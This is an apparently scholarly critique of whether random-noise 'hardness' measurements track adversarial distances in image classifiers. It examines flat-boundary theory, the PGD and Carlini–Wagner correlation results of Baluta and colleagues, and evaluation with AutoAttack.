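| Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 |

The prediction holds well even for the two classifiers with curved boundaries, and both measures rank the three classifiers in the same order. Fawzi and colleagues also trained two radial-kernel classifiers, whose adversarial distances were 0.16 and 0.32. They left out the noise radius for these because such classifiers often give one class "small pockets" and assign the rest of the space to the other. Noise of any size may then fail to reach the error rate for an input from the other class, so the noise radius can be infinite.

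Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between random noise and unrestricted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The direction is random when m = 1, and the attack is unrestricted when m = d. For a linear classifier, the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as ε_min, so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs one about ten times the minimum. They reported that deep networks followed this law closely.

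Franceschi and colleagues tested uniform noise in several norms. For a linear classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, they found the noise radius that caused 1.5% errors on each of 1,000 images. They fitted one constant to these results, then used it to predict the noise radius for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, with bounds from the DeepFool attack in place of ε_min. They described the predictions as accurate for every norm they tested.

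At a 1.5% error rate, the fitted formula gives an L2 ratio of 0.51√d, close to the 0.46√d from the flat-boundary formula. In L∞ it gives 0.41√d, well below the 0.64√d expected for a gradient in a random direction. Real gradients may be concentrated on fewer pixels than a random direction would be, which would make the L∞ ratio vary more from image to image.

Another of their experiments tested the relation on individual images. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels adds rounding errors that resemble uniform L∞ noise, so the adversarial distance should predict how few levels an image can have and still keep its label. The prediction was a good approximation for 8,000 ImageNet images, most of which kept their label with only 3 bits per value.

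The relation was weaker for noise limited to nearly white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues expected the noise radius to be between 0.5√d and 2√d times the adversarial distance, but it sometimes exceeded the upper limit for images with large white areas. They suggested that white pixels often form the background, so the direction of the boundary is not random with respect to this noise.

### Gaussian noise and the nearest error

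Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made the most direct comparison between noise and attacks. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a flat boundary,

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23 from the original image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the noisy images lie about 5.5 from the original, over 20 times as far away. On this account, adversarial examples are the nearest part of the same error region that noise occasionally reaches, so explaining them doesn't require separate, unusual pockets of errors.

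For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD found. They tested ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on noisy images, and one adversarially trained network, whose training images included PGD examples. Most results lay close to the line expected for a flat boundary. However, each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which hides much of the variation between images, and the PGD search stopped at a distance of 1.

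Their two-dimensional slices through image space show some of this variation. For one CIFAR-10 image, they predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but PGD found one at 0.159. The formula gives 0.081 for an error rate of 2.1%, but they report a rate of 0.21%, for which it gives 0.115. The boundary is farther away than either prediction.

For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246 if the boundary is flat. PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted as a success, the attack found an "indri" at just 0.024. If that region also had a flat boundary, 38% of the noisy copies should have fallen into it. Ford and colleagues do not report how many did.

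They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the boundary. It implies that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies have an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ). No other boundary shape with the same error rate keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat one. The theorem cannot turn a density into a bound on ε_min, because it limits distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, it places errors within 0.23 of at least half the copies, but those copies are about 5.5 from the original.

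### More than one face

A network with many labels usually has several boundaries around an input, and each boundary may have several roughly flat faces. ε_min depends only on the nearest face, while density adds up the contributions of all of them.

Suppose an input has 100 flat faces, all at distance r and facing in roughly independent directions. The density is then about 100 · Φ(−r√d/ε). For the total to be 0.001, each face must contribute 0.00001, which requires r√d/ε = 4.26. On MNIST, the hardness is therefore about 6.6r, compared with 9.1r for a single face.

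| Network | Nearest adversarial distance | Faces at that distance | Hardness at θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.12 | 100 | 0.79 |

An attacker needs a larger change to fool network B, but hardness ranks network A as more robust. If A had one face near every input and B had 100, hardness would correlate perfectly with distance within each network and still rank the two networks in the wrong order.

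Extra faces have a limited effect, however. Ten faces reduce the hardness to 7.5r and 1,000 reduce it to 5.9r, so even a thousandfold difference in the number of faces changes hardness by only about a third. Large differences in ε_min would still show up, but close comparisons, such as 0.10 against 0.12, could be misleading.

Lowering θ also helps, because hardness approaches ε_min as θ approaches zero. At a threshold of one in a billion, A has a hardness of 0.47 and B has 0.50, which is the correct order. The rare-event methods in Section 4 could therefore bring the ranking closer to that of ε_min.

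### Curves and cones

Curvature can weaken the relationship between density and distance much more. Most of a random perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend can shift the boundary a long way at the point the perturbation reaches. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.10 in 784 dimensions, as for network A, but the boundary has a different shape.

| Region with the wrong label | Hardness at θ = 0.001 |
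|---|---|
| Everything beyond one flat face | 0.91 |
| Everything outside a ball of radius 10 that contains the input | 0.69 |
| A ball of radius 10 beside the input | Unlimited |
| A cone pointing at the input, with sides 60° from its axis | Unlimited |

In the third row, the density peaks at about 0.00004 and then falls, so it never reaches the threshold. The ball is very large compared with the distance to it, so its surface would be almost flat over the length of a small attack step. Hardness would be finite only if the ball's radius were more than 160 times the distance.

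Cones are even harder to hit at random. In 784 dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given axis, so the density for the 60° cone never exceeds about one in 10⁵⁰. The density could reach 0.001 at some radius only if the sides were about 84° from the axis, which would make the cone nearly flat. An attack could still reach the tip by moving straight toward it.

Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 that the √d relation still holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature at the boundary's most sharply curved point, as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For random noise, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, or 3,920 times for MNIST, and a further constant makes the requirement much stricter. The relation may also hold for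 more sharply curved boundaries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The rare-event estimates in Section 4 suggest that real boundaries can differ from this ideal. In the MNIST example from Tit and colleagues, density rose about 600 million-fold between L∞ radii of 0.15 and 0.18. A flat face with the same density at 0.15 would give a rise of only about 27,000-fold. A boundary that bends towards the image could explain the steeper rise, although the way invalid pixel values were handled might also contribute.

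### Networks that withstand large noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, examined networks that fail under tiny adversarial changes but usually withstand much larger random ones. For one flat boundary at distance r, they proved that

density(x, ε) ≤ ½ · (1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2)

If ε is a fixed multiple of r, this bound shrinks exponentially as d grows. They concluded that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial weakness. This is consistent with using hardness, which allows the noise to grow in proportion to √d, but sampling at the scale of the attack would reveal almost nothing.

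They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in three image collections, and also tested two existing ImageNet networks. For every image whose label their gradient-based attack could change, they drew 2,000 perturbations from an L2 ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack bound. They counted the images for which at least one draw changed the label. The table compares their results with the share expected if every image had one flat boundary exactly at the attack bound.

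| Images | Noise radius ÷ attack bound | Expected with one flat face | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | 0.002% | 13.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 99% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.003% | 40.57% |
| German traffic signs | 10 | 0.02% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10 | practically 0% | 2.5% |

Values for the first three collections are medians over the networks. Most of the measured shares are far above the flat-boundary prediction, and part of the gap could arise because a weak attack overestimates the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, one flat face would produce the measured share if the true distance were about 63% of the attack bound, which is a plausible error for an attack that measures distance along a single gradient direction. Several faces or a boundary that curves towards the image would also increase the share.

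A weak attack cannot explain the second row. If the true boundary were closer than the attack bound, even more images should have changed label, but 43% kept their label through all 2,000 draws. This suggests that the wrong regions curve away from the image or are too narrow for noise to hit.

The Fashion-MNIST results therefore suggest that the ratio varies considerably within a typical network. Some images changed label under noise at five times the attack bound, while many withstood noise at ten times. Hardness is thus unlikely to be strictly proportional to the attack bound, but the two could still be strongly correlated if the attack bounds vary enough.

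### Input size

The factor of √d also makes hardness difficult to compare across image sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The required change generally fell as the resolution rose.

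One network sorts pictures of vegetable seeds using features extracted by CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text. For this network, the per-pixel change fell by nine-tenths, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, but the images had 39 times as many values, so the total L2 distance roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29.

With a flat boundary, L2 hardness would grow about twelvefold, because the distance doubles and √d grows 6.25-fold. The low-resolution network would be more robust by the per-pixel measure, but less robust by L2 distance and hardness. Hardness would also greatly exaggerate the difference in L2 distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test random noise, so these hardness figures are only predictions.

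They also checked theories that say adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. These theories assume that each class of images is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible inputs. In the real image datasets, the classes occupied such small volumes that the best-known bound was useless, giving a probability below zero. This does not undermine the flat-boundary argument, which depends on the distribution of the noise around one input, not on the distribution of natural images. The noise distribution is known exactly because the analyst chooses it.

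*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the amount of data close to a boundary from a particular attack's ability to reach it, treating these as "linked but non-identical" aspects of robustness. The amount of vulnerable data is closer to adversarial frequency than to density, since it counts inputs rather than perturbations. But the distinction applies here too, because hardness could track ε_min perfectly and still differ from the distance found by an attack that misses the nearest error.

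### Within one network and between networks

Hardness can correlate strongly with distance across the inputs of one network even if the ratio between them varies, as long as it varies less than the distances do. Suppose distances typically differ by 40% between inputs and the ratio by 10%, independently of the distance. The correlation between the logarithms of hardness and distance would then be about 0.97. If the ratio also varied by 40%, the correlation would drop to 0.71.

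Inputs to the same network share its dimension, architecture and training, so the regions around them may well have similar shapes. Two networks need not share those properties, and training can change adversarial distance and noise tolerance σ by different amounts. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise and training on PGD examples each improved both measures on average, but that noise training had more effect on σ and PGD training had more effect on distance. The PGD-trained network also departed furthest from the flat-boundary line, with errors farther away than its noise tolerance implied.

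On MNIST, the two quantities moved in opposite directions. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues resists L∞ attacks far better than an ordinary network, but Ford and colleagues found it only 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained one. This is probably because the network learned to round pixels towards black or white, which removes small changes. Gaussian noise at this level moves about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3, the limit used in training. Uniform L∞ noise below 0.3 would stay within that limit, so L∞ hardness might not reveal the weakness, while L2 hardness could.

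In other cases, noise gives a better ranking than a weak attack. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work because they masked gradients. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. When hardness and an attack disagree, it can therefore mean either that the boundary has an unusual shape or that the attack has failed.

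A roughly constant ratio is enough to explain why hardness and attack bounds agree across the inputs of one network. It does not guarantee that hardness will rank two networks correctly, because the ratio can differ between networks.

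## The test against PGD and Carlini–Wagner

If hardness is a roughly constant multiple of adversarial distance within a network, images with high hardness should also need large changes before the network misclassifies them. Baluta and colleagues tested this on the 38 networks from Section 3 (33 trained on MNIST and five on ImageNet). This experiment is their only evidence that hardness tracks the results of attacks.

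### The experiment

The test used 25 images for each network. It compared L∞ hardness with the smallest radius, out of 30 tried, at which PGD succeeded, and L2 hardness with the smallest adversarial perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. PROVERO ran with θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The test produced one correlation for each pair of network and attack, 76 in total.

Both attacks came from version 3.0.1 of the CleverHans software library. Baluta and colleagues do not state how many steps or restarts they used, which radii they tried, or how they chose the 25 images. According to the documentation page CleverHans' *attacks module*, the Carlini–Wagner attack runs 5 rounds of binary search by default, with up to 1,000 gradient steps each. Carlini and Wagner allowed 40 times as many steps in their main comparison. More iterations produce smaller distortions, according to the same page,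 so if Baluta and colleagues kept the defaults, some of their attack bounds may be larger than necessary.

The published correlations cover only images on which the attack succeeded. The paper doesn't make clear whether 25 is the number of images before or after this selection.

### What a Pearson correlation measures

Baluta and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient. For hardness values x and attack bounds y, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

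r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

An image adds to the numerator when its two values are both above average or both below. The coefficient r is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they all lie on a falling line. The line's steepness doesn't affect r, so r would be 1 whether hardness were nine times the attack bound or 126 times.

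Images with extreme values have a large influence on r, as in this invented example.

| Image | Attack bound | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Among the first four images, the correlation r between hardness and the attack bound is exactly 0. Adding the fifth raises r to 0.99. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses ranks instead of values, would be only 0.56 for all five.

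Baluta and colleagues do not report rank correlations. They published only two scatter plots, one per attack, so readers cannot check the other comparisons for outliers. Both plots are for a fully connected MNIST network with sigmoid units. All three networks of this type have correlations of at least 0.87 for both attacks, so the plots do not show what a weak correlation looks like.

If hardness and attack bounds jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r = 0.95 means that the two measures put about 90% of image pairs in the same order. The share is 83% for r = 0.86 and 69% for r = 0.57, compared with 50% for two unrelated measures.

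### The averages and the significance claim

Baluta and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.858 for PGD and 0.8438 for Carlini–Wagner. Averaging the 38 values in their table gives 0.859 and 0.835. Rounding accounts for the PGD difference but not the Carlini–Wagner difference, which they do not explain. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

The Carlini–Wagner correlations are more spread out than the PGD correlations, which the averages don't show. They are above 0.9 for 21 networks and below 0.7 for ten, compared with 15 and two for PGD. The median is higher for Carlini–Wagner (0.925) than for PGD (0.892), even though the Carlini–Wagner average is lower.

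The paper also reports that every correlation is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01. If hardness and the attack bound were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur less than 1% of the time. With 25 images and the usual two-sided test, a p-value below 0.01 requires a correlation above about 0.505, and three of the Carlini–Wagner correlations are lower than that.

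| Network | Correlation with Carlini–Wagner | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ConvSuper, trained with DiffAI (MNIST) | 0.3856 | about 0.06 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.4866 | about 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 (ImageNet) | 0.4879 | about 0.013 |

A one-sided test for positive correlation lowers the required correlation to about 0.462. The two ImageNet networks would then pass, but ConvSuper would still fail. A fourth network, ConvSmall trained with DiffAI, passes the two-sided test with a correlation of 0.5127, but only if all 25 images count. If the attack had failed on one of them, the required correlation would rise to 0.515.

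A significant result only rules out a correlation of zero, so a confidence interval is more informative. With 25 images, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.93 for a typical correlation of 0.85, 0.89 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.95, and −0.01 to 0.68 for ConvSuper's 0.3856. These intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which assumes normally distributed values, so they could be too narrow if a few extreme images dominate the correlation.

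Averaging over many networks reduces this uncertainty, but by less than it would if their results were independent. Baluta and colleagues used the MNIST images that come with ERAN, so many of the 25 images tested on each network were probably the same across the 33 networks. A badly written digit is likely to have a low hardness and a low attack bound on most networks, so a few such digits could raise the correlation on many networks at once.

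### Results by training method

Baluta and colleagues do not analyse the correlations by training method, but readers can do so by matching the network names in their table to the documentation for ERAN, where its developer, the ETH Zurich SRI Lab, lists how each MNIST network was trained. The seven networks with "Point" in their names match entries with no training defence. Thirteen others were trained on PGD examples, and four with DiffAI, which trains a network on the geometric shapes a verifier computes to make the network's robustness easier to prove.

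The remaining nine MNIST networks have no training label in their names. The documentation lists eight of them as undefended and one, the 5×100 network, as trained with DiffAI. The entry for the 5×100 network may be wrong, since it also gives 510 units when the pattern in the other entries implies 410. The table below therefore lists that network separately. For each group, the table gives the average correlation, with the range in brackets.

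| Networks | Number | PGD, L∞ | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, "Point" (no defence) | 7 | 0.88 (0.76–0.95) | 0.95 (0.84–0.98) |
| MNIST, unlabelled, listed as undefended | 8 | 0.94 (0.82–0.98) | 0.96 (0.93–0.99) |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 13 | 0.86 (0.70–0.96) | 0.84 (0.64–0.96) |
| MNIST, trained with DiffAI | 4 | 0.83 (0.69–0.96) | 0.57 (0.39–0.75) |
| MNIST, 5×100 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
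| ImageNet | 5 | 0.72 (0.58–0.81) | 0.65 (0.49–0.83) |

Hardness agrees best with the Carlini–Wagner attack on undefended MNIST networks and worst on those trained with DiffAI. For PGD, the differences between the MNIST groups are much smaller. If the 5×100 network was trained with DiffAI, the DiffAI average for Carlini–Wagner rises to 0.65, still well below that of the undefended networks.

The overall averages mostly reflect MNIST, which supplies 33 of the 38 networks. Correlations are clearly lower for the five ImageNet networks, for which analysts most need an alternative to attacks because ERAN timed out on all of them.

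Training method does not fully explain the differences in correlation. The table lists seven network designs both with and without a defence, which allows a closer comparison. The designs differ in their activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its input. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged, while sigmoid and tanh units follow a smooth S-shaped curve. The correlations with the Carlini–Wagner attack were as follows.

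| Design | No defence | PGD training, ε = 0.1 | PGD training, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMed, ReLU | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6×500, ReLU | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| ConvMed, sigmoid | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 6×500, sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ConvMed, tanh | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 6×500, tanh | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The seventh design, ConvSmall with ReLU units, has a correlation of 0.98 without a defence, 0.64 with PGD training at an unstated radius, and 0.51 with DiffAI.

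The large drops occur only in ReLU networks. Of the five ReLU networks trained on PGD examples, four have correlations between 0.64 and 0.67, while all eight sigmoid and tanh networks trained this way have correlations of 0.87 or above. The four networks labelled as DiffAI-trained all use ReLU, so their low average cannot be attributed to DiffAI alone. ReLU alone does not cause a low correlation either, because all 11 undefended ReLU networks on MNIST have correlations of 0.93 or above.

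Such large drops are unlikely to be due to chance. For ConvSmall, the 95% interval is 0.96 to 0.99 without a defence and 0.15 to 0.75 with DiffAI.

### Was the attack too weak?

The Carlini–Wagner attack may have missed the nearest adversarial examples on the defended networks. This would lower the correlation if the error was much larger for some images than for others.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives some evidence that defended MNIST networks cause this kind of trouble. Gradient-based attacks on the L∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues worked well in L∞, the norm used in training, but not in L2. For one image, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels found an adversarial example in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had explored. Because its gradients were misleading, the L∞-trained network even appeared more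 robust to L2 PGD than a network trained against L2 attacks.

This would explain why the two columns differ for some defended networks. ConvSmall and ConvBig, both trained with DiffAI, have PGD correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, among the higher values in the table, but Carlini–Wagner correlations of only 0.51 and 0.75. If so, hardness may be a reasonable guide to the true L2 distance on these networks, and the Carlini–Wagner bound may be a poor one.

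It could also explain the role of the activation function. A ReLU unit has zero slope for negative inputs, so a network that blocks small changes by keeping units at zero leaves a gradient-based attack little gradient to follow. Sigmoid and tanh units always have some slope, though it can be very small. This is a conjecture, though, and the evidence on weak attacks comes from a network trained on adversarial examples, not with DiffAI.

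Running a stronger L2 attack on the three ConvSmall networks would test the explanation. If the original attack was too weak, the correlation for the DiffAI version should rise from 0.51 towards the 0.98 of the undefended version. If it stayed low, the cause would have to be in the network or in the hardness values.

PGD also misses adversarial examples, but this probably lowers the correlation less. Tjeng and colleagues, who could find the exact minimum distance on their networks, observed that PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the permitted region. An attacker who tries 30 radii in increasing order will often find such an example at the next radius or the one after. The bound is then only slightly too large, so most of these errors should be small compared with the differences between images.

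### Or did the shape of the boundary change?

Random noise and attacks may instead reach a defended network's decision boundary in different ways. Ford and colleagues' results suggested that L∞ training on MNIST makes a network round pixels towards black or white. An L2 attacker can get past this rounding by making large changes to a few important pixels. Random noise with the same L2 norm changes all 784 pixels slightly, and the rounding removes these small changes.

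Hardness would then depend on how much noise it takes to push many pixels past the rounding threshold at once, while the attack bound would depend on a few important pixels. The two could vary quite differently from one image to the next. In L∞, both the attacker and the noise may change every pixel by up to ε, so the rounding affects them more similarly. Rounding could therefore also explain the lower L2 correlations, and Baluta and colleagues' results are not enough to distinguish this explanation from a weak attack.

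The undefended MNIST networks fit the flat-boundary model from Section 5 fairly well. With a single flat boundary, L2 hardness is an exact multiple of the distance, while L∞ hardness also depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. Correlations should therefore be higher for L2 than for L∞, and they are on ten of the 15 networks listed as undefended. This is only mild support, because the L2 and L∞ columns also use different attacks, and rounding the PGD bounds to 30 radii would lower the L∞ correlations slightly.

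The ImageNet networks are the ordinary pretrained ones from the Keras library, so neither a defence nor rounded pixels can explain their results. Inception-v3 has the lowest correlation with both attacks, DenseNet121 the second-lowest, and VGG16 the highest. This agreement between the attacks suggests a shared cause, such as boundaries whose shape varies more between images, rather than a problem with one attack. But with only five networks and such wide confidence intervals, the similar ordering could be a coincidence.

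Coarse hardness values are another possibility. The ImageNet runs that measured PROVERO's speed used only four L2 radii, up to 14/255. If the correlation experiment used the same radii, many images probably had identical hardness values. Baluta and colleagues do not list the radii they used for either the L2 or the L∞ comparison.

### How much the images differ

The correlation is high only if the distances vary more between images than the ratio of hardness to distance does (Section 5). If the distances on a network are all similar, the correlation can be low even when hardness predicts each image's distance accurately.

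Robust training could narrow the spread by moving the most vulnerable images away from the boundary. Baluta and colleagues do not report the mean or the spread of either measure, so this explanation can't be checked for most of the networks.

ERAN's documentation reports that ConvBig, a network trained with DiffAI, correctly classifies 929 of the first 1,000 MNIST test images. The verifier proved that 775 of these have no adversarial example within an L∞ radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so the network can no longer classify it by shape. For most images, the distance to the nearest adversarial example therefore probably lies in the narrow range between 0.3 and 0.5.

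Yet ConvBig's correlation with PGD is 0.96, one of the higher values in the table. The remaining 17% of images may explain this. A few vulnerable images with much lower hardness and attack bounds than the others can produce a high Pearson correlation, even if the two measures barely agree on the order of the robust majority. A rank correlation, or a Pearson correlation without the vulnerable images, would show whether this happened.

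### Images that the attack could not change

The choice of images could also matter for ConvBig. The network is proven robust within 0.3 on 775 of the 929 images, so PGD could succeed within that radius on at most 154, or 17%. The documentation says that ERAN comes with the first 100 test images, and PGD could then succeed within 0.3 on about 15 of those. To get 25 successful attacks on this network from those images, Baluta and colleagues would have had to try radii above 0.3. Otherwise, the correlation must be based on fewer images.

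Leaving out failed attacks affects the correlation in two opposite ways. It tends to lower the correlation by removing the images with the largest attack bounds, which narrows the range. It also tends to raise the correlation by removing the images on which the two measures disagree most. For example, if a defence masks the gradient, an attack may find no adversarial example near an image even though random noise easily changes the network's label for it. PROVERO would give this image a low hardness, while the failed attack would make it look very robust.

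Such an image would be one of the best arguments for measuring hardness, because sampling would have found a weakness that the attack missed. But the test uses attack bounds as the reference, so the image would count against hardness if the analysis included it. Reporting how many attacks failed on each network, and the hardness of those images, would have made the results much easier to interpret.

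### Which comparisons the experiment made

Baluta and colleagues measured the correlation between hardness and attack bounds, which can be well above ε_min, but they describe their main result as a strong correlation between hardness and ε_min itself. Their 2021 conference abstract more accurately describes a correlation with the "perturbation bounds" reported by the two attacks.

Each correlation was calculated across images for a single network. Baluta and colleagues recommend hardness for comparing two networks, but they did not test whether the network with the higher average hardness also has the higher average attack bound. They had 25 hardness values and up to 25 attack bounds for each of 33 MNIST networks, so they could have averaged both and compared the two rankings. They also did not compare hardness with attack success rates at a fixed radius.

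All the published correlations use θ = 0.001, so it is unclear whether hardness would agree better or worse with the attacks at a different threshold. The paper also doesn't compare hardness with a simpler measure, such as the difference between the correct label's logit and the next-highest logit, which requires one run of the network instead of hundreds of thousands. Images near the decision boundary tend to have a small difference, so it may well correlate with attack bounds too. Without this comparison, we don't know how much of the agreement depends on measuring density.

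### No published replication

No one appears to have published a replication, although most of the materials are available. PROVERO's code is public, and the ETH Zurich SRI Lab provides the MNIST networks for download. Anyone repeating the experiment would still have to choose the attack settings and radii, and those choices might change the correlations.

The closest contrary finding comes from research on probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations under which a model still predicts the correct label. In *How many perturbations break this model?*, Olivier and Raj cite Robey and colleagues (2022) as showing that probabilistic and adversarial robustness are "largely uncorrelated". *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* describes a training method that improved probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 over several existing methods, but gave slightly lower accuracy under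 PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks than standard adversarial training.

These findings do not contradict the correlations that Baluta and colleagues reported. Probabilistic robustness is measured at a fixed radius, while hardness is a radius, and the new training method's results compare different networks. Hardness could still rank each network's images well even if the average density of adversarial examples poorly predicted which network resists attacks better.

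## Whether the agreement carries over to comparing models and to stronger attacks

Baluta and colleagues measured how well hardness agrees with attacks across the images of one network, but they recommend it for comparing networks. Getting from one to the other takes an inference with two premises and a conclusion:

- across a network's images, hardness rises and falls with the attack bound;
- the attack bound rises and falls with ε_min;
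- therefore a network with a higher average hardness has a higher average ε_min, and is more robust.

The correlations in Section 6 support the first premise, strongly for undefended MNIST networks and less strongly for ImageNet networks. The second premise depends on the attack's strength, and attacks have improved since 2020. The conclusion would not follow even if both premises held perfectly.

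### A perfect correlation and a wrong ranking

Suppose an analyst measures three images on each of two networks.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, attack bound | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Network A, hardness | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Network B, attack bound | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Network B, hardness | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Hardness is nine times the attack bound in network A and six times in network B, so the correlation within each network is exactly 1. An attacker needs larger changes to fool B, but A has the higher average hardness. Pooling all six images would give a correlation of only 0.24.

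The ranking is correct only if the networks differ more in distance than in the multiple that connects distance to hardness. B's average bound is 17% larger than A's, so B's multiple could be up to 14% smaller than A's before the order reversed. In Section 5, going from one flat face to a hundred lowered the multiple by 27%. Pearson's coefficient does not depend on the multiple, so the 76 published correlations do not measure how much the multiple varies between networks.

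Small samples add to the problem. If hardness typically varies by 40% between images, an average over 25 images has a standard error of 8%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 11%. A comparison could easily rank two networks in the wrong order even if their true averages differ by 10%. Testing both networks on the same images would reduce the error, though by an unknown amount.

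### Two correlations in a chain

Even within one network, the two premises support a weaker conclusion than they seem to. If hardness and the attack bound have a correlation of r, and the attack bound and ε_min have a correlation of s, then the correlation between hardness and ε_min can lie anywhere between

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

For PGD, r averaged about 0.86. If s were 0.9, the correlation between hardness and ε_min could be anywhere from 0.55 to nearly 1. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet, where r averaged 0.65, the range would be 0.25 to 0.92. The upper ends are possible because hardness might follow ε_min more closely than the attack does, in which case the attack's errors would lower r.

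Nobody knows s for most of these networks, because finding it requires the exact ε_min. The best alternative is to measure how much stronger attacks change the results of weaker ones.

### AutoAttack and its successors

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, has become the standard way to estimate robust accuracy. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One of these maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio:

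(highest wrong logit − correct logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct label, the ratio is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 does not change the ratio, so the inflated logits that protected defensive distillation from earlier attacks would not affect it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network repeatedly.

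RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, ranks its entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues put the evaluation time for the top two CIFAR-10 entries at about 115 and 177 hours on one GPU.

Their own attack lets the perturbation exceed the permitted radius, which helps the search escape local optima, and then pulls it back inside. It succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 networks from RobustBench, using about 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many gradient calculations.

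Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss so that their attack maximises the probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the correct one. Combined with one other attack, it took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and found lower robust accuracy on all 29 RobustBench networks they tested, though only by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points.

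They also ran 17 attacks together on ten CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The percentages of test images that five of the networks still classified correctly were as follows.

| Network | Plain PGD | AutoAttack | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mixing" | 74.96 | 68.06 | 67.07 |
| RWRN-70-16 | 73.98 | 71.10 | 71.00 |
| WRN-70-16 | 73.60 | 70.70 | 70.56 |
| WRN-28-10, one version | 70.65 | 67.75 | 67.57 |
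| WRN-28-10, another version | 70.31 | 67.31 | 67.20 |

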